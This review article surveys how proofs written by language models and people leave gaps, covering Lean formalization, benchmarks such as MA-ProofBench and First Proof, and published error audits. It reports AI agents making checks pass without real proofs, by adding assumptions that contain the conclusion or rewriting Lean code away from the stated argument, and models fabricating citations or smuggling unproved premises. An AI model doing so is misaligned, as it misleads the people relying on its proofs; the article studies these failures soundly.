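Experts and automatic graders both miss some gaps when they check proofs. A proof assistant is software that accepts a formal proof only if each step follows from what came before by a fixed rule, so any omission, whether routine or fatal, stops the check. Most recent work that pairs language models with a proof assistant uses Lean, which has a large library, Mathlib, of theorems that a proof can cite.

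### The parity proof in Lean

When Lean divides natural numbers it rounds down, so `n / 2` is the floor of n/2 and `(n + 1) / 2` is its ceiling. Here is the floor-and-ceiling identity with only the even numbers dealt with:

```
theorem floor_times_ceiling (n : ℕ) :
    (n / 2) * ((n + 1) / 2) = n ^ 2 / 4 := by
  obtain ⟨m, h | h⟩ := Nat.even_or_odd' n
  · have e : n ^ 2 = 4 * (m * m) := by rw [h]; ring
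    have a : n / 2 = m := by omega
    have b : (n + 1) / 2 = m := by omega
    rw [a, b, e]; omega
```

The line beginning with `obtain` uses a library theorem, that every natural number is 2m or 2m + 1 for some m, to split the proof in two. The lines after the dot finish the case n = 2m. Lean then rejects the proof and lists what remains:

```
n m : ℕ
h : n = 2 * m + 1
⊢ n / 2 * ((n + 1) / 2) = n ^ 2 / 4
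```

The symbol ⊢ marks a goal, a statement still to be proved. The missing case now appears as an unfinished goal, together with the assumption that defines it. Writing "let n = 2m" at the start would not avoid this case, because Lean would require a proof that such an m exists, and no such m exists when n is odd.

A writer who wants to postpone the odd case can add the line `· sorry`. `sorry` is a placeholder that closes any goal, and Lean accepts the file with a warning. A text search finds every `sorry`, whereas a reader of a prose proof can mistake "it is easy to see" for a reason. But `sorry` doesn't show whether the skipped claim is true, since it would also close the false goal that 2² − 1 is divisible by 24.

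### Steps that rest on nothing

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (May 2026) tests models in a much smaller language than Lean. Its 15 tasks use only the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", or the logic of equations, so a model can't rely on remembered theorems. Many of the proofs use natural deduction, whose rules resemble ordinary argument.

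In natural deduction, a proof by cases fails if any case lacks its own argument, because the conclusion then depends on something the proof never established. If a proof assumes A and derives C, it has established only "if A then C" once the assumption ends.

The checker allows small slips in notation and reports the first substantive error. This separates poor reasoning from poor notation, but, like the USAMO graders' labels, it doesn't count later errors. On the basic proof-writing task, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 94% of the time, DeepSeek 3.1 49% and GPT-4.1 35%. On a harder task, o3 succeeded 22% of the time and o4-mini 6%. All of these models are from 2025. The strongest of the 24 models in the study often produced a good overall plan for a proof even when individual steps failed.

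Models also often wrote steps that they rejected when the researchers showed them the same inference on its own. Gemini 3 Pro was similarly inconsistent when it graded the cupcake solution. Some unjustified claims may therefore come from models that know the relevant logic but don't apply it while writing. The tasks contain no ordinary mathematics, so the study doesn't measure how often this happens in olympiad proofs.

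### Unfinished proofs in mathematical analysis

*MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) tested models on 200 Lean theorems in analysis, half from undergraduate textbooks and half from doctoral qualifying exams. Each statement ends in the placeholder `sorry`, which the model must replace with a proof. An attempt counts only if Lean reports no errors, no `sorry` remains, and the model has not changed the theorem statement. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, solved 16% of the undergraduate problems and 5% of the doctoral ones within eight attempts.

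The researchers sorted a random sample of failures into four types. The most common were citations of Mathlib theorems that don't exist or don't fit, and "incomplete proofs", which have an unfinished goal or a `sorry`. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 80 incomplete proofs in the doctoral sample, many more than the other two models.

Many formal proofs are probably incomplete for reasons other than the gaps found in ordinary proofs. Sometimes a model does insert `sorry` to skip a hard part of the argument, which leaves an explicit unjustified claim. In other cases, it uses an automatic procedure that is too weak for the step. Lean's `linarith`, for instance, is meant for linear inequalities. If a model applies it to a nonlinear one, the goal may stay open even though the inequality is true and any reader would accept it.

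Pu and colleagues also had three models prove the same theorems in ordinary mathematical prose, and GPT-5.5 judged these proofs. Each model wrote one prose proof per problem and made 32 attempts in Lean. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 100 at each level.

| Model | Prose, undergraduate | Prose, doctoral | Lean, undergraduate | Lean, doctoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90 | 75 | 1 | 0 |
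| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 85 | 66 | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 66 | 42 | 1 | 0 |

The judge, GPT-5.5, surely missed some gaps in the prose proofs, but these can't explain much of the difference. Suppose it accepted every valid proof and 26.7% of the invalid ones, which is its false acceptance rate on *AdvancedMathBench*. About 66 of GLM-5.1's doctoral proofs would then be valid, yet GLM-5.1 proved none of those theorems in Lean. Most of the difficulty must be in writing Lean, so a failed formal proof is weak evidence that the model's argument has a gap.

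Translating the problems into Lean also exposed a missing case in at least one of them. A doctoral exam question asks for a proof that, in a certain kind of space, every closed convex set C contains a point nearest to any given point x₀. The empty set is closed and convex but contains no points, so the printed statement is false for it. The Lean version adds the assumption that C is not empty. An examiner would hardly expect students to mention this, but in Lean a theorem must hold for every object that meets its stated assumptions.

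### Twenty-five notes on a published proof

Formalizing a whole research proof lets us compare faults in human work with those found in models' work. MIP\* = RE is a theorem about how much a referee can verify by questioning two provers who share quantum entanglement but can't communicate. Its proof relies on a test of whether the provers' answers come from a single polynomial. The analysis of an earlier test had a gap that affected several later papers and the original proof of MIP\* = RE, so researchers replaced that test with a weaker one.

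In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe how AI agents under human supervision formalized the roughly hundred-page proof for the replacement test. The formalization took 63 days and 126,367 lines of Lean. Unlike the models in MA-ProofBench, the agents could read Lean's error messages and revise their work over many sessions.

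When the published proof and the Lean version seemed to disagree, an agent filed a "gap note" and the human supervisors decided what to do. Of the 25 notes, nine turned out to involve no discrepancy, 13 led to repairs of the formalization, and three led to corrected theorem statements. Some of the 13 repairs replaced a wrong estimate in the paper, so not all of them reflect mistakes by the agents.

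Three notes concern endpoint cases:

- One step draws k distinct values from a set of q, which is impossible if k is greater than q.
- A lemma about rounding measurements has an argument for errors ζ above 0 and up to ¼, which leaves out ζ = 0 and large ζ.
- Another step needed a separate argument for polynomials of degree d = 0, the constants.

In all three, the result still holds, and a short extra argument covers the omitted values, as with the odd numbers in the parity proof.

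Two other notes also involve boundary values, and there the printed claims are false. The proof works by induction on m, the number of variables, and one step relies on the inequality

(1 + 1/(100m))(m² + 3) ≤ (m + 1)².

For m = 2, the left side is about 7.04 and the right side is 9, and the gap widens as m increases. But for m = 1, the left side is 1.01 · 4 = 4.04, which is greater than the right side, 4. A sharper estimate from earlier in the argument can fix this error by lowering the left side to 2.42.

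The other false claim is in the main theorem, which assumes only that k ≥ md and so allows k = 0 when d = 0. The theorem's bound on the error has k² as a factor, so at k = 0 the bound is zero, which implies that provers who may sometimes fail the test still agree perfectly. No added argument can prove that, so the Lean version requires k to be positive. It also requires k ≥ 400md, which a later step needs. The original condition, k ≥ md, was a typographical error.

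Most of the remaining corrections concern intermediate error bounds that were too small. One printed bound grows in proportion to k, but the losses add up to a multiple of k². The main result still holds with the printed final bound, given the two conditions on k.

Specialists wrote this proof, and it still had missing cases and unjustified claims. Under *AdvancedMathBench*'s strict rule on recoverable errors, graders would have to fail it. But this is only one proof, and it is many times longer than an olympiad solution, so it can't show whether people leave gaps more or less often than models do.

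### How a gap can survive without a placeholder

The agents left gaps of their own, and counting placeholders did not reveal them. In the parity theorem, a writer could add this assumption to the statement:

```
(hodd : ∀ m, n = 2 * m + 1 →
    n / 2 * ((n + 1) / 2) = n ^ 2 / 4)
```

The odd case then follows immediately from `hodd`. Lean accepts the proof with no `sorry` and no warning, although the writer has proved only the even case.

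An early version of the main theorem in Lu and colleagues' project included its own conclusion among its assumptions, so it proved only that the conclusion implies itself. In another early theorem, the agents had to find operators close to a given measurement. The formal statement left out the closeness requirement, so the agents satisfied it with a trivial operator on an unrelated one-dimensional space.

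On 29 April 2026, only one `sorry` placeholder remained in the library, but 114 of the 283 tracked statements were not fully formalized. Restoring the intended statements raised the number of placeholders to ten, and the agents removed the last one on 23 May. The project adopted the rule that leaving a `sorry` is better than adding an assumption, and began using a program to scan for assumptions that looked like unproved steps. When the researchers later ran it on the library as it stood on 6 May, it flagged 63 declarations.

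### Published proofs about chemical computation

In *Ripple* (July 2026), the computer scientists Chen and Huang found similar gaps in a different field when they used publicly available AI models to formalize the theory of computing with chemical reactions. In this theory, a system of reactions computes a number α if the concentration of one chemical approaches α over time.

A published theorem converts such systems into ones that work with fractions of a fixed population. Its proof implicitly assumed that the computed quantity always stays between 0 and 1. That can fail even when α itself is in this range, because the quantity may rise above 1 before settling down to α. To close the gap, Chen and Huang pass the quantity x through a filter y that obeys

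y′ = (x − y)(U − y),

where U is a fixed number between α and 1. The value of y moves towards x, but its rate of change falls to zero at U, so if y starts below U it can't cross. It still converges to α.

The original argument is missing a case because it covers only systems that never overshoot. Another published construction contained an unjustified claim. The claim relied on Catalan's conjecture, the statement that 8 and 9 are the only consecutive perfect powers, without citing it. Preda Mihăilescu proved the conjecture in 2002, so the claim is true, but few readers could have supplied the reason.

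A third published argument keeps a total constant by adding a chemical whose concentration changes to offset the combined change in all the others. Real reactions can't always do this, because if another chemical increases at a rate x₂, the balancing one would have to decrease at that rate even when none of it was left. Chen and Huang repaired this construction as well.

### A checked theorem beside an unchecked text

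If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, but prose that accompanies it may still have gaps. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) first show this with a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for all x ≥ −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The faulty proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 this product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean never checked the faulty argument.

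Bastounis and colleagues' main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI released a written proof with a Lean version, which it describes as formalizing "the results presented in" the paper. In October 2026, they reported two differences between the versions.

One example is a lemma about a function φ on a torus, a square with opposite edges joined. The lemma recovers φ from F, its rate of change in a fixed direction. The written version bounds the first m derivatives of φ using m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem requires m + 5. Both arguments break F into waves with frequencies k. Solving for φ can multiply the size of a wave by up to a constant times 1 + |k|. With m + 4 derivatives, the proof ends with a sum of terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻³, and the Lean proof has a similar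 sum with exponent −4. In two dimensions, such a sum is finite whenever the exponent is below −2, so the written bound appears to be correct, although Lean has not checked it.

The other, larger difference is in an estimate of the effect of pressure. The Lean bound includes a quantity that the written bound avoids, and the Lean proof reaches it by another route. The written argument cites a theorem about certain operators, whereas the Lean proof needs only an easier special case. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it covers every moment in the time interval rather than "almost every" moment. Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare.

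They say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They object to treating the code as a check of the written argument. An AI system can revise its Lean code until Lean accepts it without preserving the original reasoning. If a written step is wrong, the system can succeed only by replacing it. Two examples can't show how often the code and the written proof differ in the rest of the paper, but they do show that referees still need to check the written proof.

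The formal statement needs checking too, because Lean's conventions can hide a missing case. Bastounis and colleagues define a number as the smallest n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, since x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's operation for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so Lean accepts a proof about this nonexistent number. The agents in Lu and colleagues' project made a similar mistake when they wrote a function that returned 0 where it had no data, which made a later claim false.

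Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can decide in general whether a definition of this kind refers to anything. No translator can therefore be right about every text, but people can still compare a particular paper with its formal version. For the polynomial test, an author of the original proof checked the main Lean theorem against the published one, and Lu's team traced its definitions down to Lean's basic terms. The project also links each claim in the paper to its Lean counterpart, and its gap notes record where the two differ, so readers can see which printed steps Lean has confirmed and which the agents had to replace.

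## Reports from research mathematics

Research problems rarely come with a rubric or a reference solution, and most model-written research proofs have no Lean version. Only a handful of specialists may be able to judge such a proof. In 2026 some of them began publishing detailed accounts of where these proofs fail.

### Ten questions with unpublished answers

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posed ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). Each question had a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never appeared online, and the mathematicians kept the answers encrypted for about a week. In their own trials, they asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think for rigorous proofs. According to Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models produced confident proofs for all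 ten questions, but only those for Questions 9 and 10 were correct. A nearly identical proof for Question 9 already existed. For Question 10, the model's method was faster than that of Tammy Kolda, who had set the question and planned to borrow from the model's method.

Solutions to Mohammed Abouzaid's Question 8 show how a proof can fail even when its separate parts are correct. The question is about a surface made of flat polygons in four-dimensional space, with four polygons meeting at every vertex. Each polygon is Lagrangian, a condition from the geometry of classical mechanics, and the problem is whether the surface can be smoothed while staying Lagrangian. The two best solutions both showed correctly how to smooth a small region around a vertex, but they then had to fit the smoothed regions together.

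The difficulty resembles one that arises in rounding off a wooden cube. Suppose the method for rounding an edge requires two flat faces that meet in a straight line. If someone has already rounded the corners, the faces are no longer flat near the ends of the edge, and the method doesn't apply there. One of the solutions has this fault because its step at the vertices changes the surface near the edges. The other wrongly asserts that the edges and vertices have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. Every edge ends at a vertex, so a neighbourhood of the whole edge always overlaps any neighbourhood of that vertex.

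Abouzaid knew there must be a gap because neither solution discussed whether its choices at neighbouring vertices and edges were compatible, but finding the false sentence still took careful reading. The proofs can be repaired only with long calculations, so the gap hardly counts as fillable.

In Question 2, the model gave a false reason for the decisive step. It had correctly reduced the problem to showing that a certain integral is not zero. To do this, it wanted a function V that makes the integrand constant wherever it isn't zero, and it justified the existence of V by a "standard Howe-vector existence result". Paul Nelson, who set the question, explains that the property the model claimed for V never holds. In the simplest case, the integral is a Gauss sum, such as

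1 · ω + (−1) · ω² = i√3, where ω = −½ + (√3/2)i.

The sum is nonzero, but its two terms, ω and −ω², differ. The coefficients 1 and −1 are fixed up to a common factor, so no choice of V makes the terms equal.

ChatGPT's argument for Question 4, an inequality about polynomials with only real roots, never used the fact that the operation in the inequality preserves real roots. The inequality is false for polynomials in general, so the argument could not have worked.

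OpenAI also tried the ten questions with an unreleased model and feedback from mathematicians. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six solutions had a high chance of being correct, but Howlett reported that mathematicians had already found possible holes in at least one. The Stanford mathematician Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, puts the number of correct solutions after expert review at about five. A majority of assessors accepted six solutions from Google DeepMind's system Aletheia.

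### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, in June 2026, for which the organizers ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems. Thirty specialists refereed the anonymized solutions, with two or three assigned to each. A proof with a gap needed only minor revisions, and passed, if the referees judged that a mathematician in the field could fix the gap so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction.

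The table counts the editors' final decisions. ProofCouncil and the UCLA system mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro, while Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. ProofCouncil has only nine solutions because of a technical fault.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
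| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Seven problems had at least one passing solution. The referees often complained that proofs treated routine parts meticulously and glossed over the hardest steps. In at least eight of the 22 failed solutions, a decisive step relied on "standard arguments" or a citation that didn't supply what the proof needed. The prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had asked for a complete proof or careful citation of every intermediate statement.

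Problem 3 is a good example because its routine part is short. Some weights add up to 1, and each is kept independently with probability p. The problem is to find every p for which the total weight kept is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are.

If there are two weights of ½ and p is between ½ and 1, the total reaches p only if both are kept. This has probability p², which is less than p. If there are three weights of ⅓ and p is between ⅓ and ½, at least two must be kept. This has probability 3p² − 2p³, which is also less than p. Apart from ½ and 1, which do work, only values of p up to ⅓ remain possible.

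The UCLA system and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both used two lemmas for this remaining range, attributing them to published papers that don't contain them. The referees rejected both solutions. They constructed a counterexample to one of the UCLA system's lemmas and noted that a slightly weaker form of one of ChatGPT's is an open conjecture.

ProofCouncil's solution passed, although it proves the property only for p = 1/k and, when k is at least 6, for p = 2/k. The mathematicians who set the problem had no complete answer either, as their proof covers p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. So the referees preferred a partial answer with sound reasoning to a full answer without it.

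In Problem 5, an incorrect citation hid a missing case. The question was whether a certain random process has at most one invariant distribution, meaning one that stays the same as the process runs. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found an invariant distribution and cited a theorem as if it applied to every starting point. The theorem covers only *almost* every starting point, so it can leave out a set of points that has probability zero under the known distribution. A second invariant distribution could be concentrated on those points, so the proof omits the most important case. The editors remarked that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error. ProofCouncil solved the same problem with a new approach that impressed the referees.

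Results from a third round came out in October. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Siege, which is based on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five problems and received zero for each. Scores range from −1 to 1, so declining is better than submitting a proof that earns a negative score. The problems were different from those in June, so the higher scores may not be due entirely to better systems.

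### Eight proofs with smuggled premises

In June 2026, Arnesh Banerjee and Ayushi Bhattacharjee used the mathematicians' comments on the February trials to classify the errors. Their paper, *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, describes four patterns:

- Citation fabrication means inventing a paper, a lemma or an attribution.
- Premise smuggling means asserting a non-trivial claim with neither proof nor citation, usually in words that make it sound like common knowledge.
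- Silent reformulation means solving a related, easier problem.
- A local-to-global gap is a failure to check that correct local steps fit together, as in Question 8.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written for Questions 1, 2 and 5. They found premise smuggling in all eight and no confirmed case of a fabricated citation.

Question 1 is whether a certain random field in three dimensions keeps an equivalent distribution when a smooth function is added to it. Two distributions are equivalent if they give probability zero to the same events. The answer is no. One of the proofs reached the wrong answer by valid deduction from a false claim, that the field's distribution is equivalent to that of a simpler one, the Gaussian free field. The claim was described in the proof as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". Martin Hairer, who set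 the question, notes that it is true in two dimensions and false in three.

The study also tested a detector that searches for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and uses a language model to judge whether the claim needed support. All five claims it confirmed were real cases of smuggling, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. The detector missed the other four proofs because they had no such phrases. One of them applied a named theorem to a case the theorem doesn't cover.

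The study's result of eight out of eight doesn't establish a general rate. It tested a single model, weaker than those in the February trials, on three questions chosen because they had already produced smuggled premises or false citations. Only one person read the proofs. The five proofs for Questions 1 and 2 reached false conclusions, so each had to contain a faulty step. Premise smuggling could be much rarer in proofs that reach the right answer.

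### The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with claimed progress on 372 open problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and about half of the manuscripts were unverified at publication. OpenAI withdrew three for errors in less than a day, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Liu attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and adds that OpenAI revised fourteen more manuscripts within days.

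The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. The share with errors must be at least that high, because this count includes only faults that somebody noticed and OpenAI acted on within days. The count also includes faults other than gaps. A wrong sign is a calculation error, and a revision can correct anything from a misprint to a missing lemma.

The closest thing to an audit is a check of eleven preprints, each claiming progress on a central problem. OSVerify, the checking method described earlier, found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Liu, a member of the group that developed OSVerify, reports that OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes and that experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after revision.

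The eleven preprints were prominent papers, not a random sample, so this result may not hold for the rest of the release. If the sample had been random, the result would suggest that at least three-quarters of the release contains such a mistake. The developers of a checking tool also have a reason to publicize its successes. The summary does not divide the mistakes into unjustified claims, missing cases and other errors.

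Two of Liu's other examples show why a language model's failure to find errors is weak evidence that a proof is correct. Claude and GPT models found no error in twelve rounds of checks on a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places and suggested a fix. In another manuscript, OSVerify found a major error, GPT-6 Pro repaired it, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found a second error that broke the proof. Repeated checks also often missed the same error in the controlled experiments.

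Gaps can also come from the instructions a system works under. Rethlas, a proof-writing system that Liu helped build, must quote the full statement of every outside result it uses. In a proof about algebraic groups, it needed a theorem from a copyrighted book. To avoid reproducing the text, it cited a related theorem in a freely available survey, but its statement lacks a part that the proof needed. The book's theorem includes that part, so citing the book instead closes the gap.

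### From individual cases to a rate

A well-documented case proves that a particular failure occurs in a particular system, and often shows how it occurs. Question 8 is an example, in which local arguments don't fit together. One case is enough to refute a claim that a system never leaves gaps.

To estimate how often gaps occur, researchers need to know which proofs could have been included, and they must check the apparently successful ones as carefully as the failures. Neither condition holds for the October manuscripts. OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, and readers paid most attention to the famous ones. Selection also makes success rates hard to estimate, so *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on conjectures sampled at random from recent papers. This removes the bias in choosing problems, but experts would still have to check the resulting proofs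 for gaps.

The June round of First Proof comes closer to giving a rate, because the organizers published every solution with the referees' reports. Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed. The organizers had kept only problems that several models failed to solve in preliminary tests, so the pass rate applies to problems chosen to be difficult.

### Can people keep up?

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object that releases like OpenAI's will overwhelm the people who have to judge them. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians accept a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing, generalizing and reusing its proof. Models can now produce arguments at almost no cost, while human attention remains limited.

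DeMillo and Lipton don't think Lean solves this problem, though they note that Lean had verified 162 of OpenAI's papers. Someone still has to check whether the formal definitions match the intended ones. Their example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces,

V − E + F = 2,

where V, E and F count the vertices, edges and faces. The formula holds for a cube, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0 and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Euler took for granted that a polyhedron has no holes or cavities, and mathematicians needed another century to state the condition properly.

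Lean itself can have bugs. During what Terence Tao called the "summer of Lean soundness bugs", Lean accepted invalid proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Nanoda, an independent checker, failed to catch the errors. Even when Lean accepts a proof, readers still have to trust the software, though programmers can fix a known bug and recheck the proofs.

DeMillo and Lipton argue that a proof nobody can learn from is effectively useless, even if it is correct. Several mathematicians have addressed this by making models' proofs readable. After an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) quotes their description of the paper as a "short, digested, human-verified version". *Solution of Laczkovich's Lipschitz mapping problem* (2026)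 credits GPT-6 Astra with the whole proof of a key proposition, which the paper's author rewrote to make it easier to understand.

In a third case, Rethlas found a counterexample to a conjecture that certain polynomials attached to matroids (structures that generalize linear independence) have only real roots. Human authors turned the construction into a general method and produced a polynomial whose coefficients fall and then rise again, which refuted a second conjecture that Rethlas had not addressed.

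These examples refute the claim that such proofs are useless, but they don't show that mathematicians can digest hundreds at once. First Proof needed 30 referees for 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each. At that ratio, OpenAI's release would need about 555 referees. Liu, who builds systems that write proofs, agrees that checking has become the most demanding step. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* argues that making derivations effortless to check does not reduce the overall burden of verification.

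The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge found with Claude, was released as a Lean formalization of reportedly 17 million lines with a short explanatory note. Nobody can read that much code, so people have to concentrate on the formal statement and the main ideas.

### Models that check published papers

Models can also reduce the burden by finding gaps in human work. The mathematician Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published papers (*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, 2026). It flagged a mistake in five of them, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five. Some of the mistakes were stated theorems that have counterexamples.

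One of the papers was Castillo-Ramirez's own, from 2023. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol flagged an incorrect description of the kernels of certain maps in the proof of Theorem 17. According to its output, the theorem still seems to hold with the correct description. A coauthor had noticed the same mistake a few months earlier.

This approach is attractive because a specific objection is easy to check. If a model reports that a lemma fails for n = 2, a mathematician can test that value in minutes, whereas verifying the whole paper could take weeks. Missing boundary cases are especially easy to check because testing a single value can be enough.

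Five correct flags out of five is a small sample. If only 55% of a model's flags were right, it would still get five in a row right about 5% of the time. In a larger study of published AI papers, *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts confirmed 263 of 316 flagged mistakes, or 83%. Most of those papers are not pure mathematics, so the figure may not apply to proofs.

Castillo-Ramirez also doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed. Measuring that requires papers with known errors, such as the 83 in SPOT, a dataset introduced in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. These papers contain 91 errors that led to a correction or retraction. The best model tested, o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of its objections matched a known error. Models have improved greatly since o3, a 2025 model, but a paper in which a newer model finds nothing may still contain a mistake.
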